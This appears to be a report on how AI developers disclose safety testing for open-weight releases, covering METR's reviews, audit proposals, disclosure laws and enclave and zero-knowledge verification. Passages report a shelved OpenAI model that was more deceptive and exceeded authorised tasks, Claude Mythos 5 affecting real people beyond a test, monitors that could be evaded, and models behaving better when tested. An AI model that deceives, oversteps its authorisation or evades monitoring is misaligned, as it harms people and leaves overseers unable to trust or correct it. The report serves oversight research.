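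Zhipu's card covers hacking, which is outside *STREAM*'s scope, but the standard's questions are still useful there. The card would do well on describing how Zhipu ran the tests and badly on explaining what the scores mean for an actual attack. For Inkling, Thinking Machines explains how it interpreted its results but doesn't publish them. *STREAM* can expose such gaps, but a grader who has only the report can't detect an invented score or a test that the developer chose to leave out.

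The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts grades each company as a whole. Of the seven companies in the July 2025 edition, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities. The highest grade was a C+, and Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. In the December edition, both rose to a D, and the highest grade was still a C+.

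These grades are at best a rough guide to any one release. They also cover areas such as company governance and long-term safety plans, and the institute cautioned that they reward voluntary disclosure, which is less customary among Chinese companies. The finding about which companies report dangerous-capability tests is more useful than the grades because readers can check it against the published reports.

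Companies that publish weights don't seem to be more open about other things as a result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, models and users' activity. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and the large open-weight developers Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did poorly. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and in the companies covered. Casper and colleagues conclude from their own survey that managing the risks of open models will require openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

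### Late reports and revised rules

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, in late March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. TechCrunch's *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* (2025) quoted specialists who found the document too sparse to show whether Google had kept its public commitments. Google had described the March version as experimental, which partly excuses the delay for a hosted model but would not excuse it for published weights.

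OpenAI promised in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each type of misuse. Under version 2, from April 2025, testers are instead supposed to match their effort to the access that users will have, for example by fine-tuning a model before its weights are released. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI's list of changes didn't mention this one.

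The change makes sense in principle, because few users of a closed model can retrain it freely. It also kept the requirement for open-weight models, where it matters most, and OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss a few months later. Leaving the change off the list was harder to defend, because the list was meant to save readers from comparing the two documents themselves.

The same revision removed persuasion, such as mass political manipulation, from the risks the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, its guidelines for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. It did not discuss the gap this left for open-weight models, whose users it can't investigate.

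Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules than any of its earlier models. Those rules are meant to stop people stealing the weights, and a thief who posted them online could cause as much harm as a deliberate release. The revision exempted the company from guarding against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic disclosed the change, which makes it less troubling than an undisclosed one, but the timing suggests the launch may have influenced the standard.

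A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more. Outsiders can judge those reasons only if both dated versions stay online and the company says which one it applied. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their old versions available, so people could find these changes.

### What an announced pass is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on whether a developer reports failures honestly. Suppose developers test 2,000 models, of which 10% are too dangerous to publish. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

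| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Safe models | 1,710 | 90 | 1,800 |
| All models | 1,750 | 250 | 2,000 |

If developers report every result truthfully, 40 of the 1,750 models that pass are dangerous, or about 2.3%. Among all the models tested, 10% are dangerous, so a truthfully reported pass is evidence that a model is safe, even though the test is imperfect.

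Now suppose developers explain away half of the failures, for example by deciding that a question was unrealistic or that a high score reflected memorised answers. If they do this equally often for dangerous and safe models, they announce 80 more passes for dangerous models and 45 more for safe ones. The share of dangerous models among announced passes rises to 120 out of 1,875, or 6.4%. If developers announce a pass whatever the result, the share is 10%, the same as among all the models, so the public learns nothing from the announcement about whether a model is dangerous.

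More generally, if developers explain away a share *q* of failures, the danger that remains after an announced pass is

0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8*q*) / [0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8*q*) + 0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05*q*)]

Improving the test helps much less when *q*, the share of failures that developers explain away, is high. Suppose the test caught 95% of dangerous models instead of 80%. If developers reported every failure honestly, a model that passed would have only a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. If they explained away half of the failures, that chance would be about 5.6%, more than twice what it would be with the weaker test and honest reporting.

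Overruling a failed test can be honest, since more than a third of the failures in the table are false alarms. A perfect reviewer who cleared only those would reduce the danger slightly, to 2.2%. But an outsider can't tell whether a reviewer did that or cleared whichever failures suited the developer.

The calculation also treats a pass as an announcement without scores. Published scores are more informative, because readers can compare them with other models' scores and judge for themselves, as they could with GLM-5.3's hacking results. When a developer publishes neither scores nor a threshold, readers have to guess *q* from its record, most usefully from how often it has accepted results that went against its interests.

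### Delays and a cancelled release at OpenAI

OpenAI has twice held back a model for safety reasons, to its own disadvantage. One case was the open-weight model it had planned to release in early summer 2025. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release because the researchers had made an unexpected advance, a reason unrelated to safety. On 11 July, about a week before the planned launch, he postponed it again without setting a new date. TechCrunch's *OpenAI delays the release of its open model, again* (2025) reported that the company wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that Altman cited the permanence of a release as a reason for caution.

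Moonshot published Kimi K2 the same day and took much of the attention that OpenAI might have had, but the wait lasted less than four weeks. The episode shows that OpenAI was willing to miss a date to finish its tests, but because gpt-oss passed, we don't know what the company would have done with a bad result.

OpenAI acted on a bad test result in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a closed model due out in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

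This is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't explain away every failure. But customers don't want a deceptive assistant that exceeds its instructions, so the company also had a commercial reason to fix the fault. Dangerous skills, by contrast, often make a product more valuable. A model that can find and exploit flaws is useful to security teams. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, then released it with safeguards.

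Neither decision was to cancel an open-weight release because of what a model could help people do. Zhipu's two-week delay came close to that, but the weights then went online, and the partners' findings were not published.

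## Outside reviewers and legal duties to disclose

Developers sometimes show outside reviewers evidence that they keep from the public. The reviewers can base their conclusions only on what they saw, and they can tell the public only what their contract lets them publish.

### Four kinds of outside review

| Kind of review | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can conclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
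| Methodology review | Test plans, drafts and transcripts | Whether the tests were likely to find a danger | METR on gpt-oss |
| Independent testing | The model, through an API or as weights | How the model did on the tester's own tests | SecureBio on gpt-oss |
| Government testing | The model, sometimes with its safeguards off | The same, with less commercial pressure | UK AISI on Claude Mythos 5 |
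| Full audit | The model, internal records and staff | Whether the company's claims are true and it followed its own rules | None yet for an open-weight release |

A methodology reviewer may never use the model, and so has to trust that the developer ran the tests as described. An independent tester sees how the model behaves but may learn little about how the developer reached its decision. Inkling's four outside testers, for example, could each report their own results without knowing what score would have stopped the release. Tests of published weights, such as CAISI's, happen too late to affect the decision to release them.

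Government testers can sometimes get versions of a model that ordinary customers can't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the British institute tested Mythos 5 on a simulated network without the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August 2026, although the incident also reflected badly on its own methods. It had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does as standard. A government body doesn't rely on the developer for money, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model this way.

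### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, to review the experiments in which OpenAI retrained the model for misuse. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval.

OpenAI limited the review to biological and chemical weapons and to hacking, the two areas where it had planned worst-case tests. It wanted recommendations that would draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities or add useful tests. Recommendations also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and practical within 14 business days, using data OpenAI could obtain.

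OpenAI first sent material about o4-mini, a closed model on which it had tried the method, rather than gpt-oss. The material included an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini. METR and other reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI took their advice into account when it ran the gpt-oss experiments. The timing was good because the reviewers' criticism could still change the tests, but METR gave its advice before it could see the results on which the release would depend. It judged OpenAI's response largely from the published study.

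METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| What METR recommended | Recommendations | Implemented, by METR's count | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to draw out more ability | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| A safeguard | 1 | 0 | None were urgent |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The extra one may be an urgent request for clear criteria, which METR considered only partly addressed.

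Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 was already close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model that beat the experts there too might have changed OpenAI's verdict. METR asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated how well models did, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. On METR's advice, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on material that resembled the test more closely, using procedures in which o3 had planted mistakes. The first change would tend to lower the model's score and the second to raise it, so OpenAI accepted advice that could hurt its case as well as advice that could help it.

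METR also asked how often the model refused before and after retraining, so that readers could tell unwillingness from inability. OpenAI supplied graphs that helped with this. It also described the assumed attacker's resources more clearly and, for one test, plotted how scores changed with more computing effort.

METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, assess the model's abilities as a whole, or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. As an example of what was out of scope, it describes a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to develop further. This omission is significant because one of the main benefits that supporters of open weights promise is that companies can adapt a model to their own field.

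### The thresholds METR never saw

METR's remaining urgent request was for OpenAI to give clear criteria for rating a model High, with reasons. METR did not ask to decide whether the criteria were right. OpenAI answered that it reaches its verdicts through a "holistic process" in which it considers test results, threat models and safeguards.

METR raised the matter again after reading the published study. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

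Researchers pre-register a study by writing down what they will test and what will count as success before they see the results. This stops them from changing either afterwards, provided someone else can check the original record. OpenAI may have set a sensible threshold and kept to it, but METR could not confirm either.

METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It accepts that this is difficult when developers add new tests. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. Sharing a threshold with a reviewer under a nondisclosure agreement would have placed very little burden on OpenAI, and it would have let METR say whether the retrained model came close to that threshold.

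OpenAI's right to approve METR's account led to one material change. When discussing the request for clear criteria, METR had mentioned differences between the published study and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because the company treats the content of unreleased drafts as confidential. METR complied, disclosed the removal and said its conclusions had not changed. The differences concerned the one urgent request that OpenAI hadn't fully met, and readers can't judge whether they were trivial.

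### What reviewers saw inside Anthropic

METR has since had much more access to Anthropic. Its reviews there are of closed models, so they don't cover a decision to publish weights, but they show what a reviewer can add when a developer withholds evidence for good reasons.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, argues that serious harm from models pursuing unintended goals is unlikely. Part of the argument depends on monitoring what the models do inside the company. The public version states that monitoring did not cover all of this work and could be disabled in simple ways. Anthropic withheld the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and future training data, where a model might learn how to evade its monitors.

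*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the report's internal version for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

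The public version had therefore made the monitoring look better than it was, though Anthropic had a sensible reason for the cuts. Jurkovic and colleagues could correct that impression without revealing how to evade the monitors. A similar reviewer could tell the public that a developer's biology results were worse than its summary implied, without publishing any of the test questions.

METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's written report, and Anthropic could have cut passages or blocked publication. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after receiving its comments. But a company's power to block a review weakens this kind of evidence even when the company doesn't use it, because readers can't know how many critical reviews other companies have blocked.

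Anthropic then changed its terms, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team had six members, with company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of the risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information and soon used that right heavily. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. But METR was free to state its main conclusions, reveal that Anthropic had made cuts, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. It listed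 the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which gives readers a reasonable idea of how much they have to take on trust.

METR has used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. Anthropic's August report reached a conclusion similar to February's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

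For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models, the models' raw reasoning and other non-public information. METR was studying the danger from AI agents used inside those companies, but Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also publish model weights, could presumably arrange similar access to the tests behind an open-weight release.

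### Proposals for stronger audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It calls for auditors to verify developers' safety claims using non-public information, and to examine the whole company as well as its models. An auditor who checks only the best-known model may miss a more dangerous one used internally. The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify.

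| Level | Usual length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, test logs, decision records and staff | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
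| 3 | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers near the frontier and the second for the most advanced. They consider the cost figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they did not think the top two levels were feasible yet, but thought they might become so in early and late 2027 if investment began soon.

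A second-level audit would have answered several questions that the gpt-oss review left open. The auditor reruns a sample of the developer's tests, looks for selective reporting, and reads the records of the release decision. The auditor would need to see the threshold to check that the developer had respected it. A first-level auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value.

The higher levels are meant to detect deliberate cheating, which Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed in a podcast as the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A developer could cheat by giving auditors a safer model than the one it releases, and some models may behave better during a test without anyone telling them to.

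Brundage and colleagues write mainly about closed models and say that only part of their scheme applies to open weights. Much of the scheme depends on monitoring a model after release and withdrawing its certificate if the developer makes a major change. For an open-weight model, the auditor has to do the important work before release, including attacking a version retrained for misuse.

Time could be a bigger obstacle than money. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four months later. A three-month second-level audit would have taken up most of that interval. An auditor could start during training and then check the final version, but the developer would have to plan the audit long before it knew whether the model was any good.

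### Who pays the auditor

If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the developer happy. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They say payment must never depend on the verdict, but recognise that this isn't enough, since an auditor may still hope for more work or fear losing access.

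Their proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, restrict movement of staff between auditors and developers, and make financial ties public. It would also limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client. Other industries often set this limit at 10% or 15%, which would be hard to apply to AI auditors because there are so few frontier developers. A firm that earned all its income equally from seven of them would get about 14% from each, exceeding a 10% limit with every client.

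Brundage and colleagues want developers to stop paying auditors directly, and call for progress towards this by the end of 2026. At the third level of their scheme, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. They also propose an official body to inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors, as the United States has for financial auditing. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it had withheld.

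The proposal's backers have expertise that it needs, but they have interests too, since some of their employers would gain from more demand for audits. Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes these audits. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, including money from employees of leading AI companies and from the AI Underwriting Company. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account, and three work for METR.

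### What developers object to

Anthropic supports outside evaluation but argues that it can't publish everything its evaluators see, because some information would help criminals and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. These are reasonable objections to full publication but weaker objections to letting a reviewer see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions such as supervised offices, locked-down computers and legal penalties for leaks. An auditor who works for several developers might still carry ideas between them, and export controls could prevent some foreign staff from seeing the material.

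Developers also want to be free to use judgement and revise their rules, as OpenAI does with its "holistic process". They can do this without secrecy. OpenAI, for example, could show a reviewer the threshold and explain any departures from it.

Smaller developers can fairly object to the cost of audits. The main training run for gpt-oss-120b cost about $4 million at ordinary rental prices, so a first-level audit would have added roughly 7–14% to that cost, and a second-level audit about 25%. If audits remain voluntary, careful companies will also take on expense and delay that careless ones avoid. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is why they want wide participation.

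Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra thinks companies don't yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor would therefore have to replace the company's opaque judgement with their own.

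Cotra is writing about loss of control, and the objection is weaker for some claims about open weights. Auditors can check whether a retrained model scored below o3 on a test, or whether a developer carried out the fine-tuning it described. But they would struggle to verify Thinking Machines' claim that Inkling wouldn't "meaningfully" increase risk, because the company never defined the word.

### What the law requires

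None of the following arrangements makes a developer obtain official approval before publishing weights. They differ mainly in who gets to see the evidence.

| Arrangement | What the public gets | What government gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | At most a summary of the safety report | Test results, before release from companies that follow the code and otherwise on request | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement powers in August 2026 |
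| California's SB 53 | A summary of risk assessments and their results, with redactions | Reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar summary | Reports of serious incidents | Signed in December 2025, with duties due to begin in January 2027 |
| US federal testing | Whatever the testers or the company choose to publish | The results of its own tests | Voluntary |

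### Where Europe's open-source exemption ends

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them. The European Commission's AI Office can request this record, including test results. Constantin explains that the Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some of the duties in this part of the Act, unless they are classed as carrying "systemic risk". Open-source developers must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy.

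The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties for new models began. The 2.1 million hours it reported on Nvidia's H100 chips allow a rough estimate. If each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its top speed at a common training precision, the total was

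2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

This is less than a third of the EU threshold, so European law probably didn't presume systemic risk for the open-weight release with the best published evidence. Counting other computation used to develop the model could raise the figure, however.

Developers can also lose the exemption because of their licence terms. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence isn't open-source if it requires large users to seek separate permission. Muse Spark Open's licence has such a condition, so Meta probably couldn't use the exemption even if the model were small.

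Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report with their test results and why they consider the risk acceptable. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. The code asks them to publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials may therefore have test results that people downloading the model haven't seen.

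Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. It still has to obey the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. By the same estimate, gpt-oss-120b was trained with about one-thirtieth of the SB 53 threshold. The law's main duties apply to developers of models above the threshold that have annual revenue over $500 million. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. This includes open-weight releases, because the law's definition of release includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

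A company can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so investigators could ask for it if a model later causes harm. Companies must also explain how they set their risk thresholds, but a definition in words, such as OpenAI's definition of High, seems to be enough. The law doesn't clearly entitle the public to the score that METR wanted to see.

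California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow its own published framework. Penalizing companies for not following their frameworks makes written promises more meaningful, but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary safety policy, and OpenAI has a separate document on its legal duties. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute about Anthropic's framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, called it weaker than the voluntary policy and said it placed no binding limits on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility.

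New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban, which would have applied directly to decisions about weights, and brought the law much closer to California's. New York still requires developers to report serious incidents sooner, within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. Brundage and colleagues find that both state laws only partly cover deliberate misuse, the main worry about open weights, whereas the European code covers it fully.

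### Voluntary testing in the United States

No federal law requires developers to hand over the results of dangerous-capability tests before a release. Some developers voluntarily let the government test their models. Brundage and colleagues report that early testing by CAISI and UK AISI found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. Anthropic agreed to such testing after the Fable 5 shutdown.

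Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a weaker promise than one to publish their findings, and the law does not require companies to keep it.

Congress could still override the state rules. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would replace much state AI law with federal rules. Amodei points out that Anthropic supported SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version. Mowshowitz thought parts of the draft were stronger than a rival federal bill and parts were weaker. He wasn't convinced that it would be better than passing nothing, because it would remove state protections.

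## Technical ways to check a result without revealing the test

A developer can't publish a test that explains how to get past the hard steps of making a nerve agent. People outside the company still want to know whether it ran the test, which model it tested and what score would have stopped the release. METR ran into this problem with gpt-oss, when OpenAI mentioned pre-registered thresholds but didn't show them. A developer can use cryptography or special hardware to answer some of these questions while keeping the test secret.

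### Fingerprints posted in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. This lets a developer make what cryptographers call a commitment, by posting the fingerprint of a secret document today and showing the document to someone later. That person can recalculate the fingerprint to check whether the document has changed.

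Suppose a developer has a secret test of ten tasks and will withhold the weights if a version retrained for misuse passes seven or more. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the character "7" into a string of 64 characters beginning 7902699b. For "8", the string begins 2c624232. If the developer posted the string for "7" and later claimed that the threshold had always been eight, anyone could disprove this by hashing "8" and comparing the strings.

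However, a reader could work out the threshold by calculating the fingerprint of every number from 0 to 10 and seeing which one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to the 7 before calculating the fingerprint, and reveals both the number and the string to prove what the threshold was.

Before testing, the developer would post four fingerprints.

| What the developer fingerprints | Who can check it later | What the check would catch |
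|---|---|---|
| The weights it plans to release | Anyone who downloads them | Publishing a different model |
| The version retrained for misuse | An auditor | Reporting the score of a weaker version |
| The questions and marking scheme | An auditor allowed to see them | Dropping hard questions or changing the marking |
| The threshold | Anyone, once the developer reveals it | Moving the threshold after seeing the score |

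People who download the weights can check their fingerprint with one standard command. If Chatbot Arena had posted the fingerprint of the Llama 4 version it ranked, users could have seen on release day that Meta was offering a different model for download.

A retrained version of a model won't have the same fingerprint as the downloadable weights, so an auditor needs other evidence that it was made from them, which the auditor could get, for example, by repeating the retraining. Even a harmless change, such as storing the weights less precisely to save memory, alters the fingerprint, so the developer has to register every version it tests or releases.

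Fingerprints are easy to produce, but they show only that files existed on a given date and haven't changed since. The developer may still have invented the score or never run the test. A developer could also publish the threshold itself, which is simpler than fingerprinting it.

### Running the test inside a sealed chip

A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. In a process called attestation, the chip uses this key to sign fingerprints of the software it is running, and anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature to learn exactly which program handled the data.

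*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model inside an enclave without showing the auditor the weights or the developer the questions. The developer sends its encrypted weights into the enclave, and the auditor sends the questions and the program that marks the answers. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the marking program. The statement goes into a public log.

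The design also has a preparation step, in which an enclave converts a model into a smaller version and signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the two versions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the same step could cover fine-tuning. The signed statement would then provide the missing evidence that the version a developer retrained for misuse came from the weights it plans to publish.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. The cost of 100,000 tokens rose from $0.12 to $5.80, a roughly 48-fold increase. Using general-purpose processors made the work about 22 times as expensive, and the enclave roughly doubled that cost.

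Even at that price, a developer could afford to test a small model. Running a set the size of Meta's bottleneck tests, with 440 answers of 2,000 tokens each, would cost about $51 but take five and a half days. Model size is a bigger obstacle, since Muse Spark Open has about a hundred times as many weights as the model in the prototype. Compression could also make a signed result understate the capability of the model people will download. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the full one scored 58.9%.

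Everyone involved has to trust the company behind the enclave, which was Amazon in this case. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the test on several companies' hardware, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then leak the weights or the questions. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, adds that enclaves offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. The developer may own the building where the chip is, which would give it that access.

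### Pilots with Anthropic, Google and government institutes

In 2024, staff from Anthropic and UK AISI tried out an enclave with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. They used GPT-2 in place of a secret model and five rows of a biology data set in place of a secret test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Computation took only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the code.

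On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind evaluations using real confidential material. The evaluators could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, and Google could not see their questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute that promotes audits, used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a benchmark consortium, about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

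*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which each side checks the enclave's signature, sends in its files through an encrypted connection, and approves the other side's code before anything runs. Some of that code is secret, so the plan was to let the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google couldn't do this for Gemini because the model relies on the company's own routines, and replacing them would have been too much work. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it.

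An enclave is supposed to keep data safe from the computer's owner unless that owner colludes with the chip's manufacturer. In this pilot, Google developed the model, owned the computer as the cloud provider, and helped verify the enclave by checking its signature. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than an enclave is meant to require. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to improve it.

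The pilot is good evidence that two organisations will put real secrets into an enclave. The public learned little about Gemini from it, because Trask and colleagues published no scores. Google was already offering the model to customers, so no release depended on the outcome. The model ran on one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Enclaves on such chips reduce computing speed by less than 5%, a much smaller slowdown than the Cambridge prototype's. However, the largest models need many chips working together, which the team has not yet tried.

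In March 2026, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a research agreement with OpenMined on testing models when the model, the data or the questions have to stay confidential (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*).

Enclaves could be most useful in the weeks before an open-weight release. With an enclave, CAISI and UK AISI might have tested the weights of Kimi K3 early without giving Moonshot a reason to fear a leak. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes strong incentives to keep weights secret, with an exception for companies that plan to publish them. But these companies also have reason to keep their weights secret until the tests are finished, because a bad result could lead them not to publish.

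### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret behind it. A developer can use one to show that a model with a particular fingerprint gave particular answers, while keeping the weights secret. People can check the proof on an ordinary computer without trusting the maker of an enclave.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proves test scores. The software translates the model's calculations into a long list of equations. The developer runs the test as usual, then produces a proof for each output, showing that the equations hold for that output and weights with the posted fingerprint. The developer can publish all the outputs with their proofs, or combine the proofs into a single proof of the overall score.

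In the basic version, the questions are public. A developer can also hide them, but South and colleagues note that a score on a completely unknown test means nothing by itself. They suggest publishing a fingerprint of the test, so that a developer can at least show how successive models did on the same questions. The developer could also prove separate facts about the questions without revealing them.

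The proofs were slow to produce. For a toy language model with 250,000 weights, one proof took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key file, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. The system needs a separate proof for every token, so a 500-token answer would have taken 16 days unless the developer produced many proofs at once.

Proofs have become much faster since then. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) described a proof for GPT-2 that took under 25 seconds. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a rival system the same month and compared it with FlashProve.

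| System | Largest model | Speed of proving | Does the proof hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 weights | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | Under 25 seconds per proof | Yes |
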